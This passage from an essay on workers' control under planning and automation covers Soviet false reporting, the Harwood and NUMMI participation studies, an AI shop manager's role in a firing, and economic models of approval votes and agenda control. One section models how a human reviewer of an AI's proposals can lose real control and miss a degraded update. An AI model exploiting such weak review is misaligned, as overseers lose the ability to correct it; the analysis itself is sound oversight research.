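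By refusing, he was also defending his workers' wages. The planners had left those wages out of their calculation, and he told them so in his answer. This was useful feedback from inside the loop, but the planners could act on it only by changing rules they had no authority over.

Other managers gave the planners less honest information. Soviet officials used the word *pripiski* for recording output that a factory had never produced. *Forging Success* (2009), a study of false accounting by Soviet managers between 1943 and 1962, opens with a statistical official who calls *pripiski* "a system" that had survived decades of monitoring. Gerovitch reports that computers didn't solve the problem later, because lower-level officials still distorted the figures to present a rosy picture and people exchanged accurate information only locally, like forbidden books.

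A Soviet manager entered his own figures, so he had some control over what Moscow knew. Chinese delivery riders had no such control, because their phones reported how fast they really went, and their time limits shrank. A network that measured output directly at the machines would have taken the Soviet manager's control away, which is one reason to expect automated sensing to shift power towards the centre even if nobody changes the rules.

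### Whose power it was

The ministries constrained the planning network. If they had wanted OGAS, the Soviet Union would probably have built much more of it, despite the shortage of computers. Managers also constrained the network, in a more limited way, because the planners' improved schemes failed where managers had reasons to resist them. A false report let a factory miss its target while Moscow believed it had met it, but didn't lower the target.

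It is harder to find anyone who could steer. Gerovitch mentions that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to get approval to produce an ordinary flat iron. If 60 officials each independently signed 99% of proposals, only about 55% of proposals would get through. Any one of them could block the iron, but none could get it made alone, and the households that needed irons had no part in the approval.

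How safely people could resist also depended on their rank. The official in *Forging Success* said that courts rarely punished false accounting at any level, and that when the authorities did pursue offenders, they concentrated on minor ones and acted less forcefully the more important the offender was.

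## What workers gained from taking part in decisions about their own work

Most Chilean workers never learned that Cybersyn existed, and those who did would have needed training to build a model of their factory. People need much less help to judge how they do their own jobs. If participation gives workers any control, that control should be easiest to find in decisions about their own jobs, where researchers have looked for it since the 1940s.

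### The pajama factory

The Harwood Manufacturing Corporation made pajamas in Marion, Virginia. Its owner, Alfred Marrow, was a student of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, and in 1939 he asked Lewin for help with low output and high turnover. Harwood paid by the piece, so a worker who had to learn a new job lost money until she got her speed back. Many workers resented being moved to new jobs, and some quit. Lester Coch, the factory's personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist who had trained under Lewin, tested whether workers would accept a new job more easily if they took part in planning it (*Overcoming Resistance to Change*, 1948).

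Managers had already decided that the jobs and the piece rates would change. The changes were minor. One group, for instance, had to stack finished pajamas in a box instead of on a sheet of cardboard. The experiment varied how much say each group had in the details.

| Group | Part in the change | Output afterwards | Quits in 40 days | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pressers | Managers explained the decision and took questions | Fell to about two-thirds and stayed low for a month | 3 (17%) | Grievances over the piece rate, hostility to the supervisor |
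| 13 folders | Chose representatives, who helped design the job and set the rate | Back to the standard 60 units an hour within two weeks | None | One hostile act |
| Two groups, of 8 and 7 | Everyone helped design the job and set the rate | Recovered within days, then rose about 15% above the old level | None | None |

The 17% who quit were only three people. If three of the 46 workers were going to quit anyway, the chance that all three would be pressers is 18/46 × 17/45 × 16/44, or about 5%. The difference in output is stronger evidence, because it lasted for weeks and varied with the degree of participation.

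The groups differed in other ways. The pressers already had a reputation for holding down output. They also got a plainer explanation than the others, who saw two similar garments and heard that the one made in 1947 had sold for half the price of the one made in 1946. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the explanation, or because the folders were easier to deal with.

A second trial deals with part of this problem. Coch and French broke up the pressers' group after 32 days and scattered its members around the factory. Two and a half months later they brought 13 of them back together for another pressing job of similar difficulty, and this time everyone took part in planning it. The women who had resisted the first change quickly reached the expected output. This is the best evidence in the study, although by then the pressers also knew that the company might break up a group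 that resisted.

### What the experiment left out

Coch and French measured resistance to a change that management wanted. A group that cheerfully accepted a bad change would have scored well on output, quits and grievances. No group could choose to keep its old job. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017), in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research*, conclude that Harwood's workers influenced methods but not goals. French had acknowledged this limit in 1945, when he wrote that a psychologist at the factory had to work "explicitly within the framework of the major goals of management".

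The pressers did have a goal of their own. Lewin described how they held their output to 50 units and turned on a member who produced more. After the company broke up the group, that worker reached 92. Lewin's team regarded this loyalty to the group as an obstacle, but it also let the workers keep to a limit they had set themselves, against the company's wishes, for as long as they stayed together. The group with no official say may have had more influence over how hard its members worked than the groups that helped to design their jobs.

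The workers had another way to influence the piece rate. In 1946 they voted to join the International Ladies Garment Workers Union, which signed an agreement with Harwood on the last day of that year and gained the right to negotiate piece rates for them. Desmond and Wilson (2018) report in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* that William Gomberg, the head of the union's engineering section, said the union hadn't known about the experiment. Marrow thought that improbable, but agreed that the company had made no announcement. If Gomberg was right, managers were settling rates with small groups of workers without the union's knowledge, a few months after those workers had chosen it to negotiate for them.

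The two sides also disagreed about the grievances. Coch and French reported that the disputed rate proved slightly generous when checked. Gomberg recalled that Coch offered either to raise the rate or to have the union cooperate with him, and that the union refused to help him pursue "his exclusive objective". The dispute ended in a settlement, but Gomberg said tensions grew until workers walked out. Marrow said the walkout was a small protest against a local union official, and nobody has settled which of them was right.

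A union negotiator might also have questioned the two garments. Desmond and Wilson point out that US consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947, so a price that had halved was at least unusual. A general index can't show what one pair of pajamas sold for, but the workers had to decide using only the figures managers chose.

It is unclear how much the workers gained from their extra output. If a new piece rate is 10% lower than the old one, for example, a worker who produces 15% more earns 3.5% more (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035). Desmond and Wilson say that pay for Harwood's workers did not rise in proportion to their output.

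Even so, this was more than what Pateman called pseudo-participation, because the workers' ideas did change the new jobs. In the full-participation groups, suggestions came so fast that the stenographer had trouble writing them down. Harwood's earlier committee of workers and managers had also won small concessions. Management at first barred it from discussing wages or hours. When its members asked for a minute of silent prayer each day for people in the armed forces, management was reluctant to lose the time and agreed instead to five minutes once a week, which is the same total over a five-day week. The committee was later allowed to discuss wages, overtime and holidays, but management still made the decisions.

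### A weaker result in Norway

French, Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås repeated the experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory and reported it in *An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory* (1960). The groups that took part in decisions produced no more than the groups that didn't. But participation improved some workers' attitudes to management and to their jobs, mainly among those who thought it was a proper way to make such decisions.

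The researchers gave several reasons for the difference. The Norwegian groups decided matters such as who would do which job and how to train for it. These decisions affected speed less than those at Harwood, where workers had helped to set their pay per piece. The Norwegians also had a strong union tradition, and many thought their elected representatives should deal with management, so a meeting with the boss seemed less legitimate to them. The Norwegian workers also kept to informal limits on output, as Harwood's pressers had done, so even a group that liked its new arrangements had a reason not to work faster.

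Desmond and Wilson note that the company kept the Norwegian union fully informed. One trial in each country can't show that this caused the weaker result, because the factories and the decisions also differed. But it fits the idea that Harwood's meetings raised output partly because the workers had few other ways to protect their interests. Workers with a trusted union have less to gain from a meeting, and they can consult the union before they agree to produce more.

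### Teams that became stricter than their supervisors

At Harwood, managers were always in the room. *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993), by the American communication researcher James Barker, describes a company where manufacturing workers managed themselves. In 1988 this small maker of electronic circuit boards, which Barker called ISE Communications, replaced its shop-floor supervisors with teams of these workers. The teams planned their own work, handled their own discipline and helped choose new members.

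The workers then wrote rules for themselves and enforced them more strictly than the supervisors had. According to Barker, it happened like this:

1. Senior managers supplied the values. The company had a written vision that stressed teamwork, personal responsibility and satisfied customers.
2. Each team used those values to settle practical problems. When an order was running late, for example, members talked it over and agreed to stay until they had finished it, because a responsible team would not let a customer down.
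3. Decisions like this became habits, and members came to expect them of one another.
4. The company grew and took on new people, many of them temporary, who had not been part of those early discussions. The older members explained the habits to them as rules, and a temporary worker who wanted a permanent job had good reason to obey.
5. Teams wrote the rules down and attached penalties. One team decided that a member who came in late a third time, and did nothing to correct it, would have to go.

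A supervisor can watch only a few people at once, but each member of a team works within sight of all the others. One worker told Barker that he could once chat when the boss was away, but now the whole team could see what he was doing. The rules were also harder to argue with. A worker can complain to her colleagues about a manager's rule she thinks is unfair, but in these teams her colleagues had made the rule, based on values she had accepted herself.

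Barker called this concertive control, meaning control that people exercise together through shared values. A defender of self-management could reply that any self-governing group has to make rules, and that workers may reasonably prefer strict colleagues to colleagues who leave the work to them. This reply applies better to the workers who wrote the rules than to the newcomers, who had no more say in them than they would have had in a supervisor's rules. The teams could have chosen gentler rules about lateness, but they would still have had to ship the boards on time, and they didn't choose the delivery dates or the vision by which they judged one another.

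Barker spent a long time inside one company, so he could trace the rules back to the conversations that produced them, but he could not show how often self-managing teams turn out this way. His study shows that a centre can give up supervision without giving up much control if people accept its values and can see one another work. A delivery company's software might do something similar by publishing a league table for each team of riders and paying a bonus to the whole team.

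### The cord at NUMMI

General Motors closed its car plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. It had been one of the company's worst for productivity, quality and labour relations. In 1984 the plant reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota, which ran it. The United Auto Workers still represented the workers, and most of the first people hired had worked at the old plant.

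NUMMI's workers had two powers that few American car workers had at the time. A worker who saw a defect or fell behind could pull a cord to call the team leader. If the two of them couldn't fix the problem before the car reached the end of the work station, the line stopped. Teams also redesigned their own tasks, which industrial engineers had done at the old plant. Members timed one another with stopwatches, compared ways of doing a job, and wrote down the best one as the standard that everybody had to follow until somebody found a better one.

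Paul Adler, an American management scholar who interviewed people at the plant, gave a favourable account in *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993). He reported that by the end of 1986 NUMMI was more than twice as productive as the old plant. Absenteeism fell from above 20% under General Motors to between 3% and 4%. In 1991 workers made more than 10,000 suggestions, and the company put over 80% of them into practice. About 90% of workers said they were satisfied or very satisfied.

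The comparison is unusually good for a study of this kind, because the building, the union and many of the workers were the same. John Krafcik of MIT began it in 1986 by comparing NUMMI with the old Fremont plant, another General Motors plant and Toyota's plant at Takaoka (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012). But participation can't explain all the gains, because much else had changed. NUMMI built a different car, Toyota had designed the production system, and the workers had just been through two years in which the plant was shut.

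Adler argued that workers dislike having somebody else's method forced on them more than they dislike standard methods. The engineer Frederick Taylor had wanted experts to time each movement and tell the worker how to make it. At NUMMI, the workers did the timing and wrote the standards themselves, so they could take pride in them. Adler called this arrangement "democratic Taylorism". NUMMI had also promised in its union contract not to lay people off unless its survival was at stake, and it kept this promise when sales fell in the late 1980s. A worker who found a faster way to fit a seat could therefore suggest it without fearing for her job.

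### "Management by stress"

Adler acknowledges in *Democratic taylorism* that other observers thought the same system intensified work. The American labour writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter made this case in *Choosing Sides* (1988) and called the system "management by stress". Their argument begins with the lights above the line, which show green when a station is keeping up, yellow when a worker needs help and red when the line has stopped.

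Parker and Slaughter argued that under management by stress, a row of green lights means that the stations have time to spare, whereas a manager in an ordinary factory would be pleased to see it. Managers then speed up the line or take away a worker until some lights turn yellow, fix the weakest points and start again. They intend the plant to be always close to trouble. Each pull of the cord solves a worker's immediate problem, but managers also learn from it exactly how much more the line can take. Something similar happened to the delivery riders in China when their fastest trips became everybody's time limit.

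Teams could also put pressure on their own members. NUMMI kept few spare workers, so teammates and the team leader had to cover for anyone who was absent. They had good reason to resent a colleague who was often ill, much as Barker's teams resented one who was often late.

Adler's figures support part of this criticism. He estimated that a worker at the old plant was busy for about 45 seconds of every minute, and one at NUMMI for about 57. Over 450 minutes on the line, the difference adds up to an hour and a half of extra work. Yet most workers said they were satisfied, including many who remembered the old plant. They may have thought the harder pace was a fair exchange for a secure job and some respect, or they may have been comparing it with unemployment, and a satisfaction survey can't show which.

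Injuries are a better test because they harm workers whether or not they approve of the system. Adler and Goldoftas (1997) report in *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System* that safety regulators cited NUMMI in 1993 for paying too little attention to ergonomic problems when it introduced a new model. Workers' freedom to redesign tasks had not been enough to prevent these problems. The next model introduction, two years later, went better. Adler and Goldoftas credit the combination of employee involvement with a strong employee voice and strong regulators, which gave managers a reason to see safety as a way to keep workers committed. So Adler, NUMMI's best-known defender, also thought that involvement worked better when people outside management could challenge managers.

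Adler and Robert Cole compared NUMMI with Volvo's plant at Uddevalla in Sweden, where small teams assembled whole cars and each worker's cycle lasted hours instead of a minute. Uddevalla gave workers much more freedom over method, but Adler and Cole thought it learned more slowly, because improvements are harder to find and share when the task is long and each team does it in its own way. A reply in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* called their model "revamped and intensified Taylorism" and objected to the idea that there was only one way to organize learning.

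### Who gets the saved seconds

Adler and his critics largely agree about what workers did at NUMMI. They disagree more about who benefited, which depends on decisions that the teams didn't make. In an invented example, a team of six works on a line where a car arrives every 60 seconds. Each member has 50 seconds of work per car, or 300 seconds for the whole team. The members arrange their tools better and cut the total by 15 seconds, to 285.

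| What happens to the 15 seconds | Workers | Work per car for each | Rest per car for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 6 | 50 seconds | 10 seconds |
| The team keeps them as rest | 6 | 47.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Management moves one worker elsewhere | 5 | 57 seconds | 3 seconds |

The team controls the method in every row and makes the same improvement in the last two. The person who sets staffing and line speed decides whether that improvement makes the job easier or harder. NUMMI's teams had a good deal of control over method, meaning a say in how to reach a target. Control over purpose, meaning a say in what the target is and who benefits from reaching it, remained with the two companies, apart from what the union could win in negotiations.

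Workers still benefit from control over how they do their work. It can make a job safer and less irritating, and a cord that stops the line gives them a small power of refusal, which the riders in Meituan's system lacked. This control also passes the test of constraint at the level of individual tasks, because tasks at NUMMI would have been different if the workers had wanted them to be. But workers could pull the cord only for problems such as a loose bolt, and couldn't use it to contest the number of cars the companies wanted.

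Workers gained no more say over whether their plants stayed open. Volvo closed its Uddevalla plant in 1993. General Motors withdrew from NUMMI in 2009, Toyota ended production there in April 2010, and about 4,700 people lost their jobs.

### A shop with an AI manager

*Andon* is Toyota's name for the signal board above the line. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in April 2026 with an AI manager named Luna. Stan (2026) describes the arrangement in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The lab rented the premises for three years and provided $100,000, a company card and an internet connection. Luna's instructions were to start a shop there and run it profitably. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published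 in Luna's name, lists staff schedules among the dozens of decisions Luna makes each day, mostly without human input. When Luna gets stuck, it asks a "Board".

In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. In Stan's account, people at the lab played a large part in the dismissal, which headlines described as an AI firing a human. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further. Staff at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules, and then to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

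In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) gives Luna a larger role at the end, reporting that it went through the termination process and told the worker and the other staff. Both accounts can be true if Luna handled the messages and Andon Labs took the legal step. Only the lab could take that step, because it legally employs everyone who works in the shop.

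The lab therefore had the power to stop the dismissal, and without its prompt Luna would probably have let the lateness continue longer. It is harder to tell how independent the review was, because the same organization raised the question, pointed Luna to the rule and then approved the answer. Its approval doesn't show whether it would have blocked a recommendation it disliked. Some laws now require human review of dismissals, but this kind of review protects workers more from the software's mistakes than from an employer who agrees with the software.

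The staff had much less say. Neither Stan nor Barmann mentions a vote on the attendance policy, a staff representative or an appeal to anybody outside the lab. Workers could quit, and as employees they had guaranteed pay and full legal protections. They could also ignore Luna, at least for a time, because it ran the shop through cameras, email and a phone line and couldn't physically stop them. Barmann reports that a worker asked to buy snacks with the company card and went ahead even after Luna withdrew its permission. On another occasion, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the store.

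The worker's late arrivals also left the shop closed for hours at a time. This affected sales but didn't change the policy or the profit goal, and the worker eventually lost the job. A team like the ones Barker studied would probably have acted after the third late arrival. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, also thought a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. Luna's delay came partly from a lost document, so this one case doesn't show that AI managers are lenient. Petersson told Inc. that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

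A patient manager was not necessarily pleasant to work for. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, other workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". The lab can replace that manager whenever it likes. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the dismissal, and by December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* appeared, a screen in the shop named the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs, the centre of this loop, can also change the terms on which people work there. It added "For now" to its promise, quoted in Fortune (2026), that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

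## When a formal vote brings real influence

The people at Andon Labs who approved the shop worker's dismissal had the final say over it. A final say gives people less influence if they know only what the software has reported, or if they can choose only between its proposal and something worse. Economists have modelled both problems, and workers in Yugoslavia and Germany have held formal powers that test the models.

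### Approving what you can't judge

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a manager and a subordinate each investigate possible projects to find one to pursue. The projects look alike beforehand, and some would be disastrous, so a person who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random. The manager has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*.

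1. If the manager is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever the subordinate recommends.
2. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite. She approves it, because on average it is better than nothing and any project she picked herself might be much worse.
3. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The result depends on how far their interests match, which in the simplest version is the probability *α* that both favour the same project. If her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and his is worth nothing to her when it differs, her expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the cost of investigating.

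Suppose an AI system takes the subordinate's place and always has a proposal, so *e* = 1. Its reviewer is informed in 10% of cases, and the AI's choice matches what she would want 80% of the time. She really decides only the cases in which she is informed. In another 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8), the AI decides and happens to choose what she would have wanted. In the remaining 18% (0.9 × 0.2), it chooses something she would not have wanted.

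If she can't verify what the AI reports about an option, she never finds out about the 18%. If she can, she may notice that an option is mediocre, but she still approves it as long as it is no worse than doing nothing, because she doesn't know which other option is better.

An auditor who saw only her approvals and rejections could not detect the problem. She overrules the AI only when she is informed and disagrees, which happens in 2% of cases (0.1 × 0.2). A reviewer who understood every case would also overrule 2% if the AI matched her wishes in the other 98%. The 10% is invented, and only trials with real reviewers can measure the true figure.

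The model also explains why a reviewer may check less as the AI gets better. Her gain from checking slightly more is proportional to 1 − *αe*, the chance that the AI would otherwise choose something she doesn't want. If the burden of checking rises with the square of the share she checks, halving this chance halves that share.

| How often the AI's choice matches hers | Cases in which she is informed | Cases the AI decides | Decisions against her wishes |
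|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 4.9% |

She gets more of what she wants in each successive row, so she has no reason to complain. But she would be slower to notice if the AI changed. If an update cut the match from 95% to 50% while she still checked 2.5% of cases, she would find something to overrule in only one of every 80 cases.

Aghion and Tirole saw an advantage in a manager who can't check everything. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so a firm may do best to give each manager slightly too many people to supervise. Overload makes it more believable that the manager won't interfere than a promise to take time off would. An AI that always has a proposal doesn't need this encouragement, so overloading its reviewer still reduces her control but brings the company no extra initiative.

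Two other results apply quite directly to software. First, a manager checks a proposal less carefully when the decision is more urgent, and she approves it without looking if she trusts the proposer enough. Second, a subordinate may withhold background information that would make the manager's own investigation easier. He shares it only if he would gain more from her finding her favourite project than he would lose by no longer getting his own. If he always has his own proposal ready, he never gains from telling her, unless their interests match perfectly. A dispatch program may have no interests of its own, but the company that sells it does, and that company decides how much the approval screen explains.

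### The price of voting no

A voter may have to accept a proposal she dislikes even if she understands it perfectly. The New Haven officials who asked residents for a show of hands had agenda control. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power such control gives. In their model, only one person or body, the setter, can make a proposal. The voters either accept it or get a fallback that the law has already fixed.

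Suppose a delivery company asks its riders to vote on how much of the weekly rota its software should fill by itself. The typical rider wants 50%, which saves a lot of phone calls but leaves room to swap shifts. The company wants 100%. If the riders vote no, the company goes back to an old program that fills 20%, and everybody has to spend Sunday evening filling the rest by phone.

The typical rider wants 50% of the rota automated, so the 20% the old program can fill is 30 points too low. If she dislikes too much and too little automation equally, she will accept anything up to 80%, so the company proposes 80% and wins. If the old program could fill 45%, she would accept no more than 55%.

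| Share filled if the riders vote no | Highest share they accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 45% | 55% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In every row, the riders want the same thing, understand the question and vote freely. The rows differ only in the fallback that takes effect if the riders vote no. An approval vote therefore constrains the proposer only as far as the voters can tolerate that fallback.

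Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of a highway department that has to demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can persuade voters to spend, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old bridge's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, a proposal can pass even though every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. They also criticized a plan in the US Congress to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut spending, but legislators unwilling to end a programme might have had to accept a bigger budget for it than before.

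Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, where school boards could levy a base amount without asking the voters. The law set this base from the district's finances in 1916 and let it grow by 6% a year. A base of $1,000 in 1916 had grown to about $37,000 by 1978, while a district with no base still had nothing unless its voters approved a budget. They predicted that, other things being equal, the districts with the smallest base would spend the most, because their voters had the most to lose by voting no.

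In their model, the setter can't choose the fallback. An automated workplace may not offer that protection, since the company decides whether to maintain the old program. The fallback can also get worse without anyone planning it. If the riders and station managers stop arranging shifts by hand and forget how, a no vote that once meant 45% may later mean 20%. The company can then get 80% from the same riders under the same voting rules.

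The riders could protect themselves by gaining the right to make their own proposal. A majority would then choose 50% over 80%, whatever the fallback was. It would also help the riders if the company didn't know exactly what they would accept. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter does know, but a company that had to guess might ask for 85% and end up with 20%. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

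Allowing the setter more than one proposal doesn't necessarily help the voters. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the setter makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the outcome of the last vote. On many kinds of question, including how to divide money, she gets her favourite outcome however good the original fallback was.

In a hypothetical example, a company shares 100 units of savings with three equally large groups of riders, and any two groups can approve a change.

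| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| After the first vote, which B and C win | 0 | 31 | 31 | 38 |
| After the second vote, which A and C win | 1 | 0 | 32 | 67 |
| After the third vote, which A and B win | 2 | 1 | 0 | 97 |

A majority gains a little in each vote, but after three votes the riders have lost almost everything. These riders look only one vote ahead, but voters in Ali and colleagues' model lose even though they foresee what is coming. A company that wanted to work this way could use software to draft a new proposal every week, tailored to whichever majority is easiest to satisfy. The riders' best defence would be to agree among themselves beforehand, or to have a rule limiting how often the company can reopen the question.

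### Who spoke on Yugoslavia's workers' councils

From 1950, Yugoslavia gave the workers in each enterprise an elected council with formal power over the enterprise's plans and income. Even on paper, this power was limited. A visitor writing in New Left Review learned that at one factory, the workers' council had supplied two members of the commission that appointed the director, and the town had supplied three. The council could block an appointment in practice, but it had no legal veto. Still, few workers anywhere have held as much formal authority over their own firms.

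Josip Obradović, a Zagreb sociologist, wanted to know how members of Yugoslav enterprise councils used their formal vote. Earlier researchers had mostly asked employees who had influence, but he preferred to watch, because people are not always frank in questionnaires and many don't know who really decides. *Distribucija participacije u procesu donošenja odluka na temama vezanim uz ekonomsko poslovanje* (1972) describes how observers sat in on council meetings at 20 enterprises in four republics from 1966 to 1969. They recorded who spoke and for how long, who made proposals, and which ones the council accepted. They heard 52,812 minutes of discussion and 4,416 proposals, of which the councils accepted 2,736.

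In *Participacija*, a second paper from 1974, Obradović combined all 15 kinds of topic that came up. The groups below overlap because many managers belonged to the League of Communists, the ruling party.

| Group | Share of the workforce | Share of speaking time | Share of accepted proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8% | 74% | 71% |
| Members of the League of Communists | 13% | 74% | 79% |
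| Skilled, semi-skilled and unskilled workers | 67% | 7% | 7% |

Unskilled workers alone were more than a fifth of the workforce and made 0.3% of the accepted proposals.

Many of the most active people at these meetings weren't council members. Managers and specialists attended to explain their departments' plans. Non-members made 41% of the accepted proposals, the chair made 37%, and the other members together made 22%. Combined with the totals in the earlier paper, these shares imply that the councils accepted practically every proposal from the chair, about 61% of those from non-members, and only about 38% of those from ordinary members.

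Obradović concluded that the chairs mostly passed on proposals drafted by the expert departments, rather than drawing on expertise of their own. The chairs spoke for only about a tenth of the time, yet they made 30% of the accepted proposals on market questions and 44% of those on pay, and one person could hardly be the leading authority on both. His conclusion would fit the law's division of labour, which gave workers formal authority only over the council's decisions on proposals, while the departments prepared the proposals and the managers carried them out.

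Chairs may have succeeded partly because they often simply put into words what a meeting has already agreed, and such proposals naturally pass. But that wouldn't explain why non-members did so much better than ordinary members.

Both economic models fit some of this. Council members who knew little about the firm's markets had good reason to approve the experts' plan, as Aghion and Tirole would expect. Lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation for the results on pay. Several theorists had recommended pay for participation because it matters to everyone and requires less specialist training. Yet managers made 84% of the accepted proposals about pay, compared with 72% on market questions. General directors, department heads and other senior managers, who were less than 2% of the workforce, made 59%.

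The statistics also suggest that authority mattered more than expertise in decisions about pay. Education predicted who took part in them less strongly than it did for market questions (a correlation of 0.46 instead of 0.65), while rank predicted it more strongly (0.99 instead of 0.75). The 0.99 correlation was so high that Obradović repeated the calculation several times. Ordinary council members had ideas, making 35% of the proposals on pay, but they made only 15% of the successful ones. Whoever drafted the pay scale seems to have had an advantage that good suggestions from ordinary members rarely overcame.

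These figures count proposals, so they measure influence only imperfectly. The councils turned down or dropped 1,680 of the 4,416 proposals, but managers who feared defeat may not have proposed their least popular ideas. Aghion and Tirole warn that measuring real authority by how often people are overruled misses the proposals they never dared to make. The enterprises also weren't a random sample, because each had to employ a psychologist or sociologist who could act as the observer and who needed management's permission to attend.

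Obradović also thought that workers in some other countries probably took part even less, since many had no formal means of doing so. According to a more favorable article in The New York Review of Books, the councils fell well short of complete industrial democracy but seemed to have produced "a substantial amount of participation by workers". Both judgements can be right, since the councils may have given workers more say than they would otherwise have had while still leaving most decisions to managers.

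### Influence as workers reported it

The American psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum argued in *Control in Organizations* (1962) that the total amount of influence in an organization can grow, so that workers gain some without managers losing any. On this view, a gain for managers in these figures need not be a loss for workers. If riders tell a manager which streets flood and the manager starts to plan around those streets, both have more influence over deliveries than before. His argument holds for questions on which the two sides want the same thing, but it is less helpful when the company wants a shorter time limit and the riders want a longer one.

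*Hierarchy in organizations* (Tannenbaum et al., 1974) compared factories in Israel, Yugoslavia, the United States, Austria and Italy by asking employees how much influence people at each level had. In every country, employees thought managers had more influence than workers. The gap was smaller in Yugoslavia and in Israel's kibbutzim, which were collectively owned communities, than in Italy. American factories had little formal participation, but their workers often reported that supervisors asked for their opinions.

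The comparison suggests that formal rights help, at least as the workers saw it, though a kibbutz differs from an Italian company in many other ways. There is some reason to discount the Yugoslav answers, because a questionnaire study of Slovenian enterprises, Obradović noted, had found considerably more participation by workers than his observers saw. His own earlier research had found that council members were happier with their pay and working conditions than other workers, but felt no more like managers and were more alienated from their work. He described them as content in their alienation. A survey of satisfaction alone would have made the councils look successful.

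### A third of the seats

Germany gives employees two very different kinds of formal power. They may elect some members of a company's supervisory board, which appoints and oversees its managers. They may also elect a works council, which deals with the employer about workplace conditions. Müller-Jentsch, in *Germany*, traces works councils to the factory committees that liberal politicians, social reformers and a few employers promoted in the early industrial period, and notes that unions and employers did not always accept them as readily as they do today.

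In most German companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board. On a board of twelve, they elect four members, and the eight shareholder representatives can win every vote if they vote together. Above 2,000 employees, workers usually get half the seats, but the chair has a second vote to break ties, and the shareholder representatives can ensure that the chair is one of them. Coal and steel companies give workers a stronger position by including a neutral member on the board. In the other companies, the workers' representatives have real votes, but too few to block a decision that all the shareholder representatives support.

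It is hard to measure what such seats achieve by comparing companies with and without them, because companies that have them are generally larger and older. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, avoids this problem by using a change in German law. Until August 1994, even German stock corporations with few employees had to give workers a third of the board seats. A reform then abolished this duty for companies with fewer than 500 employees, but only if they incorporated after August 10 of that year. Slightly older companies generally had to keep their worker directors permanently.

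The researchers could therefore compare companies founded shortly before the date with companies founded shortly after it. The companies were almost the same age and faced the same economy, but only the older ones were permanently bound by the old rule. As a check, the researchers looked at limited liability companies founded in the same years, to which the reform didn't apply. If older and newer companies had differed for a reason other than the reform, the same difference should have appeared among the limited liability companies.

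They found that the worker directors had no effect on wages or on how wages differed between employees. This was true even in companies that were relatively free to set their own pay, so industry-wide wage agreements don't seem to explain it. Workers also didn't receive a larger share of the company's income. The study found no sign that worker directors drove investors away, and if anything the companies that had them invested more. Opponents of board seats had long predicted that investors would avoid companies where workers could demand a bigger share of the returns.

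Worker directors don't appear to have constrained these companies on pay, since employees presumably wanted higher wages and got the same ones as everybody else. The extra investment, if it is real, could mean the directors argued for new machines and the jobs that come with them. It could also mean managers and workers understood each other better, which would be an example of the growing influence Tannenbaum described. The result applies to minority representation in fairly young companies, so it doesn't show what workers would do with half the seats and no casting vote against them.

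### A veto over monitoring

An employer can't act on certain subjects without the works council's agreement, even though the council has no seat on the board and no say over the company's strategy. Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act lists these subjects, which include the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The rule therefore covers much workplace software, including most systems that assign tasks and record when people finish them.

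If the employer introduces such a system without an agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. If the two sides can't agree, the question goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and its decision binds both. So the council can delay the system and prevent the employer from acting alone, but it doesn't have an absolute veto.

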